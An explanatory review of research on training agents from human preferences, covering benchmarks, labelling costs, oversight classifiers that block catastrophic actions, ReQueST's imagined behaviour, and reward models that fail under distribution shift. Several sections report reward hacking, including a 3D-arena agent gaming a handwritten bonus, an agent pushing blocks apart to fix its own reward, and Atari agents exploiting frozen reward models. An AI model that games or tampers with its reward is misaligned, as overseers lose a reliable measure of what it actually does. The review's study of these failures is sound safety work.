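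Demonstrations also have drawbacks. In Enduro they made the agent worse because the expert played poorly. In Breakout, the automatic labels hurt performance because the expert never used the best strategy, digging a tunnel and sending the ball behind the wall. The method was also sensitive to small visual differences. When the researchers accidentally blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the recordings and in the agent's own frames, performance fell to zero in the games that relied on demonstrations.

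In the games where exploration was hardest, the agent needed a demonstration from someone who could already play. This weakens the optimists' argument, whose main attraction was that people can judge behaviour they couldn't produce. Recording one episode takes an expert little effort, but this approach can't help with a task that nobody can perform. The scores also depend on continued labelling. New agents trained on frozen reward models from successful runs did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

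### A standard set of tests

Another way to give people something worth comparing is to make the agent explore before anyone labels anything. PEBBLE, an algorithm that Lee and colleagues tested in their B-Pref benchmark, does this with a temporary reward for novelty. In state $s_t$, the agent receives

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest state among those it has collected. The further a state is from familiar ones, the higher the reward, so the agent tries out a wide range of movements and the first clips are varied. PEBBLE also stores all past experience and recalculates its rewards every time the reward model changes, which lets the agent keep learning from old data.

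B-Pref includes walking tasks for two bodies, Walker and Quadruped, and tasks in which a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a target. Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, their updated version of the 2017 method. PEBBLE did better in most cases, with the largest gains on the arm tasks. Both algorithms had the exploration phase, so this advantage must come from PEBBLE's other features.

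Each of the benchmark's simulated teachers has at most one human failing, so researchers can measure the effects separately. Some of these failings improved learning on Quadruped, the harder of the walking tasks, where a teacher that declared ties or skipped uninformative pairs produced better agents than a teacher that always picked the clip with the higher reward. Asking the teacher about pairs on which the reward models disagreed also helped on Quadruped, whereas Ibarz and colleagues had seen no benefit from it in Atari.

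B-Pref leaves out much of what made Atari hard. It doesn't use images, and Lee and colleagues chose dense true rewards, which change with nearly every movement, to keep exploration from complicating the results. They left images and sparser rewards for future work. They also tuned every algorithm separately for each task. People normally need a score to tell which settings work best, and someone with no written reward wouldn't have one. The algorithms may therefore perform somewhat better on the benchmark than in real use.

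### What researchers test on today

Much of the field still works on tasks like these. Meta-World, the source of B-Pref's arm tasks, is a collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as opening a door or closing a drawer. *PAWS* (2026) uses it alongside four walking and running tasks, and *PrefO2O* (2026) uses it alongside Robosuite, another set of simulated robot tasks. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses Hopper, Walker, Ant and Cheetah, four of the bodies from the 2017 work, and simulated users whose mistakes follow the B-Pref scheme. Some tests are smaller than any in the 2017 work. *PB²* (2025), for example, includes navigation tasks in a simple two-dimensional space, in which the teacher answers between 4 and 20 questions.

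Researchers usually use synthetic labels, a practice *LEMUR* (2026) describes as standard for benchmarking in the field. *SENIOR* (2025), for example, uses them for six Meta-World tasks. Some researchers collect human labels. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents averaged 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with synthetic ones across seven sets of recorded robot behaviour.

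Training on recorded behaviour has become common. In this offline setting, the agent learns from a fixed collection of past runs, with rewards assigned by a reward model, and never acts in the environment during training. This avoids the exploration problem because the collection already contains useful behaviour. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) used 400 runs per task, recorded from a script that could already do the task, with random noise added to vary their quality. A good result in such a test doesn't show that an agent could have found the behaviour by itself.

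Even within Meta-World, the results vary widely. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that plans ahead and seeks out situations where its models are uncertain. Using synthetic labels, it succeeded 97.8% of the time at closing a door, 36.4% at sweeping an object into a target and 29.9% at using a hammer. These figures are averages over all of training, so they are lower than the final success rates for tasks that the agent learned late. A version that didn't seek out uncertainty succeeded only 1.1% of the time at sweeping, so whether preference training works can depend on exploration even when rewards are dense. Nabail and colleagues compared their agent only with other preference-trained agents, so the results don't show whether hammering is hard for preference training in particular or for any agent.

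*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a small environment with a larger one more directly. It used recorded behaviour and labels from 100 crowdworkers to train a simulated four-legged robot to navigate a medium-sized maze and a large one. One reward model scored each step separately, as the 2017 reward model did. Another, the paper's own, processed a whole sequence of steps and combined several networks that could specialise in different labellers' criteria. The scores below are on a scale where 100 means reaching the goal every time.

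| Reward model | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each step separately | 44.8 | 6.4 |
| Looks at the whole sequence | 65.1 | 44.8 |

A larger maze is harder for any agent, so learning from preferences may not explain the whole drop. But within each maze, both reward models learned from the same labels and the policies trained with the same algorithm, so the difference between 6.4 and 44.8 must come from the reward models. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the one-step model's limited input, since whether a step is good depends on where the path is leading. This weakness lowered the agent's score by about 20 points in the medium maze, and in the large one it left the agent with only 6.4.

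This result partly supports both sides. A design that looked adequate in a smaller environment nearly failed in a larger one, as the sceptics warn. But a better reward model trained on the same labels recovered much of the lost performance, as the optimists would expect. On one of the walking tasks, the sequence-based models even beat an agent trained on the true reward.

In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) extended preference training to agents that have to adapt to new tasks. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on many related tasks. At test time, the network had to infer what to do in an unseen task from a few comparisons, without further training. It performed about as well as versions that received rewards instead. The tasks were again small, including simple navigation and robot control, and the labels were synthetic.

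### Reading preferences from an agent's activations

Researchers using a different method also moved from a toy environment to a richer one. They started from the idea that an agent trained around people for some other goal may already have learned something about what those people want. If so, a second network might be able to extract this knowledge from the agent's activations (the values its neural network computes internally) using only a few labels.

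In an experiment from 2020, an agent collected apples in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares. If it took too many, a simulated human became angry and switched on an electric fence. A classifier then had to predict whether the simulated human's preferences were satisfied. With the agent's activations as input, it achieved an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.8 when its input was the state of the gridworld. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

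*Extraction of human preferences* (2021) followed up on this work. Using the agent's activations again beat the baseline in the gridworld. The researchers then tried VizDoom, a 3D shooting game, where the classifier had to predict whether a monster, standing in for the human, was attacking the agent or another character. There, the activations gave no advantage over a network trained directly on what the agent could see, and the researchers dropped the idea.

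The follow-up used only 50 training examples in each environment and averaged results over ten runs. The classifier also had to predict something different in VizDoom than in the gridworld, so the size of the environment may not explain the change. Nobody compared clips of behaviour in these experiments, and the 2021 team measured only how well the classifiers predicted, not how an agent trained on their output would behave. The failure in VizDoom is therefore evidence against one shortcut for learning preferences, but it has little bearing on whether training on comparisons scales.

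## How much human time harder environments demand

In 2017, training an agent to play an Atari game took about five hours of human labelling. Christiano and colleagues estimated that those hours cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that renting the computer that trained the agent cost about $25 for a day. Free labels would have cut the total from about $61 to $25. The researchers concluded that further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost nearly as much as labelling.

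This is the optimists' best evidence on cost. Without a reward model, a person would have had to score thousands of hours of play. But the $36 covers judgements that an unskilled person can make in about four seconds each. The cost rises if judgements take longer or need an expert, and it can rise far more if the reward model needs many more judgements.

In the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, people needed a while to understand the situation even when clips were very short. With longer clips, the time they took to judge grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held. An environment that takes people longer to understand will therefore require more human time for every label.

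Human labels were also somewhat less effective than synthetic ones, which a program generates. In the Atari games, human labels often did only about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels, and in the robot tasks they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient. An estimate of human time based on an experiment with synthetic labels may therefore need to be doubled.

### Watching an agent for catastrophes

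Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) reached a much less encouraging estimate in *Trial without Error*. They wanted an agent to learn a game without ever taking an action a person considers catastrophic, even at the start. Trial and error alone can't achieve this, because the agent has to try a bad action, or a similar one, to learn that it is bad. So a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty.

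The person's decisions also trained a classifier, a network that learned to tell catastrophic actions from safe ones. After about four hours, the classifier took over the blocking from the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set the classifier to block in doubtful cases because a missed catastrophe was worse than a needless intervention.

The catastrophes were artificial: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The overseer could prevent each of these at the last moment, and so needed no skill at the game.

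Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then a classifier oversaw them, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner the death rate fell about fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but not to zero, because the agent reached states that the classifier misjudged. An earlier classifier had allowed 20 times as many deaths. The researchers fixed most of this problem by spending 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among its 20,000 training frames, which had taken hours to collect.

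Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes but never stopped entirely. In Pong, this was because the network kept overwriting what it had learned. The probability that a skilled agent would repeat a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. Oversight therefore has to continue after the agent appears to have learned to avoid catastrophes, and only an automated overseer can do that for 100 million steps.

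These labels mark single actions as "block" or "allow", whereas preferences compare clips. The standard is also much stricter, because the classifier must catch every catastrophe, while a reward model can be useful if it only steers the agent towards better behaviour. The hours therefore can't be applied directly to preference training, but the way they grow is relevant.

### How the cost grows

Suppose the classifier needs a training set of $N_{\text{all}}$ observations and a person takes $t$ seconds to judge each one. The person's total time is

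$$C = t \times N_{\text{all}}.$$

Most of those observations are harmless, and the classifier also needs a substantial number of catastrophes to learn from. Call that number $N_{\text{cat}}$. If the agent produces one catastrophe in every $\rho$ observations, the person has to sit through $N_{\text{all}} = \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$ observations to see enough of them, so

$$C = t \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

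In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophes were enough. The human time required was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours.

The middle number was low only because the agent was new to the game and kept entering the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay out, and it attempted a catastrophe only about once every 100,000 observations. If an agent had avoided the zone that well from the start, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. The last row of the table uses 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues regarded as the limit of human speed.

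| Case in Pong | Seconds per label | Observations per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner agent, as tested | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Careful agent | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | 111 days |
| Careful agent, fastest possible labelling | 0.1 | 100,000 | 120 | 14 days |

The figure of 111 days is for someone working around the clock. At eight hours a day, the work would take 333 days, for a task as simple as teaching a network that a paddle is too close to the bottom of a screen.

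Saunders and colleagues pointed out that a better learning algorithm could increase the human time needed. An agent that learns faster also stops making mistakes sooner, which leaves the person with fewer mistakes to label per hour. However, it would also reach the later parts of a game sooner.

They also estimated the time needed for Montezuma's Revenge, with a fatal fall from a ledge as the catastrophe. Agents of the time might take 100 million frames to reach every room that contains a ledge, and watching that many frames would take a person "at least a year". Working continuously, a person would need 116 days at 0.1 seconds per frame, a year at about a third of a second, and two and a half years at the 0.8 seconds measured in Pong. If the agent chose an action only on every fourth frame, as the one in Space Invaders did, and the person judged only those frames, the work would take 231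 days at the Pong pace.

The estimate also assumes that the person has to be present until the agent has seen the last room. A classifier that had learned about ledges in the first few rooms might recognise them in the others, although the Road Runner result is a reason not to rely on that. The person also doesn't have to watch while the agent wanders around familiar ground. Saunders and colleagues suggested calling the person back only when the agent is about to enter a new room, which would need a program that never fails to detect something new. The figure of 100 million frames depends on the algorithms of the time, so an agent that reached all the rooms in fewer frames would need less watching. The year is best read as an estimate for one simple procedure, which is how Saunders and colleagues presented it.

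Preference training avoids most of this work because people see only a small sample of clips, but rare events are still a problem. If an event occurs once in 100,000 frames and clips of 25 frames are chosen at random, about one clip in 4,000 will show it. If the reward model also needed 120 examples, people would have to watch 480,000 clips in 240,000 comparisons, which would take 267 hours at four seconds per comparison. That is far less than 111 days of continuous watching, but more than 50 times what an Atari game needed in 2017. The true number of examples could be lower, because a reward model doesn't have to be perfect, or higher, because a comparison doesn't show which moment in the clip mattered.

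A network that learns from fewer examples could reduce the human time needed by lowering $N_{\text{cat}}$, and an agent that seeks out catastrophes early on could reduce it by lowering $\rho$. Saunders and colleagues proposed both, along with agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to predict catastrophes without causing them.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) followed up the last idea in *Look Before You Leap*. Before each action, their system predicts several steps ahead, and a classifier checks those steps for catastrophes. If it finds one, a planner picks another action. This prevents disasters that can't be averted at the last moment, such as hitting a barrier with a puck that turns too slowly. On five continuous-control tasks, the system had fewer catastrophes than the baselines, including a version of the 2017 method. It still needs an initial period of labelling, so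 it does more to widen the range of catastrophes the labels can prevent than to reduce the number of labels needed.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

If waiting for a rare event takes up most of the human time, a system could show people an imagined one instead. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presented ReQueST, a method based on this idea.

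ReQueST first learns a dynamics model, a network that predicts what will happen after a given action. It uses this model to generate imagined sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from these labels, the system uses it to generate new sequences, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training, using both models to plan ahead. The labels are again not preferences, though Reddy and colleagues noted that people could compare the imagined sequences instead.

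The system chooses each imagined sequence $\tau$ by solving

$$\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful the person's answer is likely to be, $p$ is the probability of the sequence according to what the system has learned about the environment, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the sequence has to be. There are four versions of $J$. One favours behaviour on which several reward models disagree. Another favours behaviour with a high predicted reward, so that a person can spot reward hacking before any agent does it for real. A third looks for low predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger, and the fourth looks for anything unlike the sequences already labelled. The third most directly attacks the high value of $\rho$ in the cost formula, since the person no longer has to wait for the agent to get into trouble.

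In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal in one corner and avoid a trap near the opposite one. It started beside the goal during training but beside the trap in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used feedback only on real behaviour never learned that the trap existed, and their agents ended up in it about 75% of the time. The task almost guaranteed this result, because an agent that starts beside the goal has no reason to visit the far corner.

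Car Racing, a video game seen from above, allowed a fairer comparison because the starting conditions were the same in training and testing. ReQueST's agent still did better, with a peak reward of nearly 1,700 against less than 1,000 for the alternatives. The best value of $\lambda$ differed between the tasks. In the navigation task, the system had to be able to generate positions that the agent had never reached. It did best in Car Racing when every generated step followed the dynamics model, and strange images would also be hard for a person to label.

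Programs did all the labelling in these tests. The dynamics models learned from random exploration, which can itself reach unsafe states, but Reddy and colleagues argued that developers could use the same exploration for many tasks in one environment. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, an article for the AI company DeepMind, Leike and Reddy (2019) acknowledged that a good dynamics model could be hard to get for visually complex environments and called for tests in 3D.

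### From two dimensions to three

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran such a test with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. The agent saw a small arena in first person and had to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. The arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

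Twenty contractors each spent eight hours walking around the arena so that the agent would not have to explore at random. They were told to explore thoroughly and not fall off. Their 160 hours produced 15,000 recordings for the dynamics model. Judging behaviour took far less time. One contractor spent eight hours on 500 clips generated by the model, and a contractor spent another two hours on 200 clips that the system had chosen for their high or low predicted reward.

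The contractors judged each clip with a reward sketch, a curve drawn with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The 700 sketches yielded about 25,000 reward values in ten hours, or one every second and a half, whereas a comparison takes about four seconds and yields one choice. Sketching requires more consistency, however. The instructions specified the curve's height for each distance from an apple and the lowest possible value near the edge, so the contractors were mostly estimating distances by rule. The experiment tests whether people can make such estimates from blurry video, and provides little evidence about less clear-cut preferences.

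ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena. All of its falls during training were slips by contractors as they explored. When the researchers repeated the process without the recordings that contained falls, the finished agent was about as safe. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. An ordinary agent trained to convergence on the true reward ate all three, but fell more than 900 times even in the best case.

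The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches, roughly a third of those collected. This seems to support the optimists, since judging that many took less than four hours for a 3D task. But performance may have levelled off before the reward model had learned all it needed. Rahtz and colleagues traced many of the agent's failures to the dynamics model, whose predictions made apples flicker in and out of view and sometimes turned whole scenes into a jumble of colours. More sketches of such scenes might not help.

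The form of the feedback mattered more than its quantity. When contractors used the three labels from 2019 instead of sketches, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. The reward model had few successes to learn from, because only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed an apple being eaten. Rich feedback such as sketches offers another way to deal with rare events, because the curve rises as the agent gets closer to the apple, even if it never reaches it.

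It also created a difficulty, because an agent rewarded for being close to an apple does best by standing beside it forever. The researchers therefore wrote a bonus by hand, worth 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it would when an apple disappeared. This bonus was open to reward hacking, and the agent sometimes collected it by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, and looking back to start again. The two apples per episode therefore reflect both human feedback and the handwritten bonus.

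In total, people spent 170 hours on this task, 34 times as long as on an Atari game in 2017. Nearly all the extra time went on exploring safely, which the Atari agents never had to do. Whether that time is well spent depends on how much a fall costs. For a real robot, 900 falls could cost far more than 170 hours of contractors' time, while in a video game they cost nothing. The method also took about two weeks to train a dynamics model on eight graphics processors, and 15 minutes on 50 machines to plan a 15-second episode.

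Rahtz and colleagues were cautious about extending their figures to real work such as loading a dishwasher. Twenty people could share the exploring because anyone can walk around an arena, but few people can explore safely with a helicopter. The method also relies partly on states that are nearly unsafe, such as standing close to the edge, and some dangers have no such states. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, for example, is safe until it lets go. People must also be able to recognise an unsafe state.

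### When the agent can tamper with its reward

A second version of the arena tested whether ReQueST could prevent an agent from interfering with its own reward. This version had walls again, and two red blocks on the floor. The environment set the distance between the blocks to show how much reward the agent had earned, and an ordinary agent received whatever reward that distance indicated. Bumping into a block could change the agent's reward for the rest of the episode.

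The ordinary agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible, which fixed its reward at a high level, and it barely learned to collect apples. The ReQueST contractors gave the lowest value to approaching a block, and the resulting agent was the only one that could do the task. It still touched blocks more often than its counterpart had fallen off the edge, mainly because the blocks were close to the apples in the smaller arenas.

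People had told ReQueST in advance what tampering looked like, so the result doesn't show that it would discover a new kind. The comparison is also uneven, because a network computed ReQueST's reward from predicted images, and moving the blocks couldn't raise that reward the way it raised the ordinary agent's. ReQueST's advantage therefore comes partly from keeping the reward out of the agent's reach and only partly from teaching the agent to avoid the blocks.

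### Asking fewer questions

Asking people better questions takes less work than building a simulator. The 2017 system tried this by choosing clips on which its reward models disagreed, with mixed results. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines that aim with ReQueST's use of imagined scenarios. The system starts with several guesses about what the user wants, works out how a robot would behave under each, and searches for an imagined environment where those behaviours clearly differ. For example, to find out whether someone minds a delivery robot crossing grass, it might change the surface of a road on the map.

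In a study with 25 people, CRED recovered most of the intended reward from six comparisons per task. The median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 for carrying a cup across a cluttered table and 0.78 for choosing a delivery route. A method adapted from the 2017 work reached 0.51 and 0.38 with the same number of comparisons. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer.

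Six answers can achieve this much because they only had to determine the weights of a few features chosen by the researchers, four in one task and five in the other, whose weighted sum was the reward. A reward model that starts from pixels must first learn which features exist. To be able to check the result, the researchers had also told the participants what to prefer.

Another way to save labels is to start from a reward model that already works. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) adapted existing robot reward models to a new style, such as closing a drawer from the right-hand side. When they retrained a whole reward model on 200 new preferences, it gave high rewards to such a narrow range of behaviour that the robot might push against the table and leave the drawer open. FLoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a layer with 256 inputs and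 256 outputs, it trains 8,192 numbers instead of 65,536, which reduces the risk of overfitting to a small number of labels.

Marta and colleagues could often change how a robot does a task with fewer than 100 preferences, in addition to the labels that trained the original reward model. These preferences were synthetic, even for the two physical robots, although the researchers saw no difference on those robots when they answered the questions themselves.

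The largest claimed savings come from language models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match standard training on 200,000. If comparing two answers takes a minute, that cuts the human time from about 3,300 hours to 330. The standard method collected all its labels on answers from the original model, while the new one updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. It also used an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. Some of the tenfold gain therefore comes from collecting feedback during training, which the 2017 system already did.

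Asghari and colleagues also expect one million labels to be as effective as one billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. Throughout the experiment, a larger reward model trained on real human choices replaced people, both to provide the preference labels and to score the finished model. The experiment therefore shows that the method learns that reward model's preferences efficiently. Each comparison also concerned single answers to a prompt, not long series of actions in which the decisive event may be rare.

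### Letting a model answer

AI models can also take over some or all of the labelling. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, use a small model that measures how well an image matches a description such as "open the door". This gives a rough preference between two clips in less than a hundredth of a second. The system compares that preference with the reward model's prediction. It keeps the label if the two roughly agree and reverses it if they strongly disagree. Cases in between go to a more reliable labeller, which may be a person or a large vision-language model (one that handles both images and text), up to a fixed budget.

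On eight Meta-World tasks, this halved the number of answers needed from the reliable judge in most cases, and cut it by 80% for opening a drawer. The reduction was larger when the small model had already learned a related task. In the best case, the number fell from 25,000 to 2,500. At four seconds per answer, a person would need under three hours instead of 28. However, the small models achieved no meaningful success without the judge's help, so their labels were useful only because the judge's labels corrected them.

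The 25,000 answers a standard algorithm needed for one simulated robot-arm task are several times the number of labels the 2017 system used for an Atari game, even though the robot-arm policy received the positions of objects directly and didn't have to interpret images. The amount of human labeling required doesn't rise in step with how complex an environment looks.

Some recent systems use no human labels at all. In *CoRe* (2026), a language model writes and revises a reward formula as code, while a vision-language model compares videos of the agent to train a second, learned reward. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) has OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rank three to five images at a time. The ranking trains a reward model through the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. If $r_1, \dots, r_K$ are the predicted rewards of $K$ images, from best to worst, the probability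 of that ranking is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\exp r_i}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} \exp r_j}.$$

Each factor in the formula is the chance of picking the next image from those that remain, and with two images the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Ranking five images gives ten pairwise comparisons, so it could save human labellers time too.

Ghosh and colleagues measured about five seconds per query for Gemini 1.5 Pro, roughly what a contractor took in 2017, though a developer can run many queries at once. The tests in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* come from Meta-World, where a single image often shows how far the robot has got with a drawer or a door. They don't include the kind of rare disaster behind the 110-day estimate for Pong, and a model labeling randomly chosen clips would have to label just as many as a person would to find one.

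## Whether a learned reward survives training to convergence

Labels apply to behaviour that an agent has already produced, and training then changes that behaviour. If labelling stops while training continues, the agent often reaches situations that no label covers, where the reward model may be badly wrong. Researchers have seen this in Atari games and in tasks as small as a 20-by-20 grid. Continued labelling prevented lasting reward hacking in Atari but was less reliable in a simple gridworld.

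### How training moves an agent away from its labels

A reward model learns from a sample of clips and usually predicts well on other clips from the same source. Reinforcement learning then searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which may look nothing like the sample. Statisticians call this mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on distribution shift. Here the agent's own training causes the shift and pushes the agent towards whatever the reward model overrates, whereas in most applications the shift comes from outside, as when a hospital starts treating a different group of patients.

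Suppose that behaviour has two measurable features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that people care only about the first, so the true reward is $x_1$. In every labelled segment the two features happen to be equal. The reward model

$$\hat r = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

then gives every labelled segment exactly its true reward. It also predicts any new comparison correctly if the clips come from the same source, so more labels of this kind would not expose the error.

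An agent now maximises this reward using at most 10 units of a resource, where each unit of $x_1$ takes 2 and each unit of $x_2$ takes 1.

| What the agent buys | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units of $x_1$ | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3⅓ units of each | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 units of $x_2$ | 5 | 0 |

The agent buys ten units of $x_2$, which gives the highest predicted reward and the lowest true one.

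Any model of the form $w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$ fits these labels equally well, not just the one with equal weights. One unit of budget earns a learned reward of $w/2$ if the agent spends it on $x_1$ and $1-w$ if the agent spends it on $x_2$. The agent therefore chooses $x_2$ and gets a true reward of zero whenever $w$ is below ⅔, even if the model puts 60% of its weight on the right feature, $x_1$.

Online feedback can fix this with a single new label. Suppose a person compares the agent's latest behaviour (ten units of $x_2$ and none of $x_1$) with an old segment in which both features equal 1, and prefers the old segment. The model fits this label only if $1 > 10(1-w)$, which means $w$ must be above 0.9. The agent then switches to $x_1$.

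### Labels collected only at the start

The endless rallies in Pong came from a test in which Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time. The version that produced them gathered all its labels at the start of training. It used as many synthetic labels as the other versions, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, so neither a shortage of labels nor human error can explain its poor performance.

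The researchers attributed this to distribution shift. As the agent learns, it visits different situations, and a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so its clips show very few points won. The reward model can probably learn that missing the ball is bad, but not that getting it past the opponent is good. An agent that never misses then has nothing more to gain, so the rally continues indefinitely.

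### Frozen reward models in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues tested a reward model under more favorable conditions, with labels that covered a whole run of 50 million steps, from the agent's first attempts to its most skilled play. They took the reward model from the most successful of several runs, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the agents trained with online feedback in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier by giving useful guidance from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

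In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The new agents were therefore successfully learning to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Some of these mistakes were in timing. The learned rewards generally followed the game score well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. Each label covers a whole 25-step clip, so the model may reward the moments before a good event instead of the event itself. This hardly matters if the agent always goes on to complete the event. But if the model gives reward as the player approaches a key, for example, a new agent might learn to approach the key, retreat and approach again. The agent in the 3D arena exploited its handwritten bonus in much the same way.

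All three are hard-exploration games, and in at least two of them the many ties had left the reward model little to learn from. This fits the sceptics' view that easier tasks hide the problem. But the test used only one frozen reward model per game, and later experiments found similar failures in much simpler tasks.

### New agents in small tasks

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies relearning failures. The experiments used only synthetic labels, which included the occasional errors that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

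The researchers' first task was Cheetah, one of the simulated bodies from 2017, whose true reward is little more than forward speed minus a penalty for effort. They trained each reward model on 2,000 comparisons, spread over 50 rounds, and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds, from one million steps in total to eight million. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents on each model, making 50 new agents per setting.

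Longer training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. Every setting used the same number of labels, but the clips differed. In an eight-million-step Cheetah run that McKinney and colleagues examined, the clips came overwhelmingly from successful running, while those from a one-million-step run covered the whole range from poor to good. They suggest that a reward model with few examples of the transition from bad movement to good gives a beginner poor guidance. This seems to be the reverse of the problem in Pong, where labels on a beginner's play did not work for a more skilled agent.

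Most studies judge a reward model by the score of the agent that trained with it. A researcher who used that score to choose among these settings would have picked the reward model that worked worst for new agents.

The second task used a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. McKinney and colleagues calculated the new agent's near-optimal policy directly from the learned reward, so poor results could not come from bad luck in training that agent. When the reward model was a single network, some new agents did substantially better than the originals, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward model was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original.

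The original agent spent most of its time inside, so few labels covered the outer room. With so few labels, a network can give some outer square a very high reward by accident, and a new agent that considers the whole grid will go there. Averaging helps because separate networks tend to make different errors. If one network gives an outer square a reward of 20 and the other four give it 0, the average is 4, which is less than the 10 available inside. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so this difference could not be detected from their scores.

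In an even smaller task, a 10 by 10 grid with the goal in one corner, training the original agent for longer made the learned reward less like the true one, by a standard measure of the distance between reward functions. New agents trained on this reward still learned the task well. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple world an agent either finds the best policy or fails completely, so a slightly worse reward is unlikely to affect its performance. They also warn that remedies from small experiments, such as averaging several networks, may not work at a larger scale, and that the Atari failures may have a different cause.

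Someone who only needs an agent for the environment in which it trained can keep the original agent and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method should count as learning a policy rather than a reward. The method also loses the benefit that Leike and colleagues claimed in 2018, that developers could later plug a more capable agent into the same setup.

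### Accurate reward models that teach the wrong thing

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that reward models can pass a natural safeguard, a test on unseen comparisons, and still produce very bad agents.

They started with an agent that could already do the task and made it act at random 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the time, so the runs varied widely in quality. For the largest dataset, a program compared every pair among 324 runs, producing 52,326 labels, nearly ten times as many as were used for an Atari game in 2017. They fitted a reward model to these labels, tested it on 1,770 comparisons from 60 other runs, and used its rewards to train new agents for a million steps with no further labels.

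The three main tasks were Reacher (the arm task from 2017) and two simulated care tasks, in which a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm. The last column gives the total reward that the learned model assigned to each agent's behaviour.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward | Predicted reward (learned-reward agent / true-reward agent) |
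|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 / 124 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The last column shows that the reward model scored the bad agent higher than the good one in every task, so the agents did not simply fail to learn.

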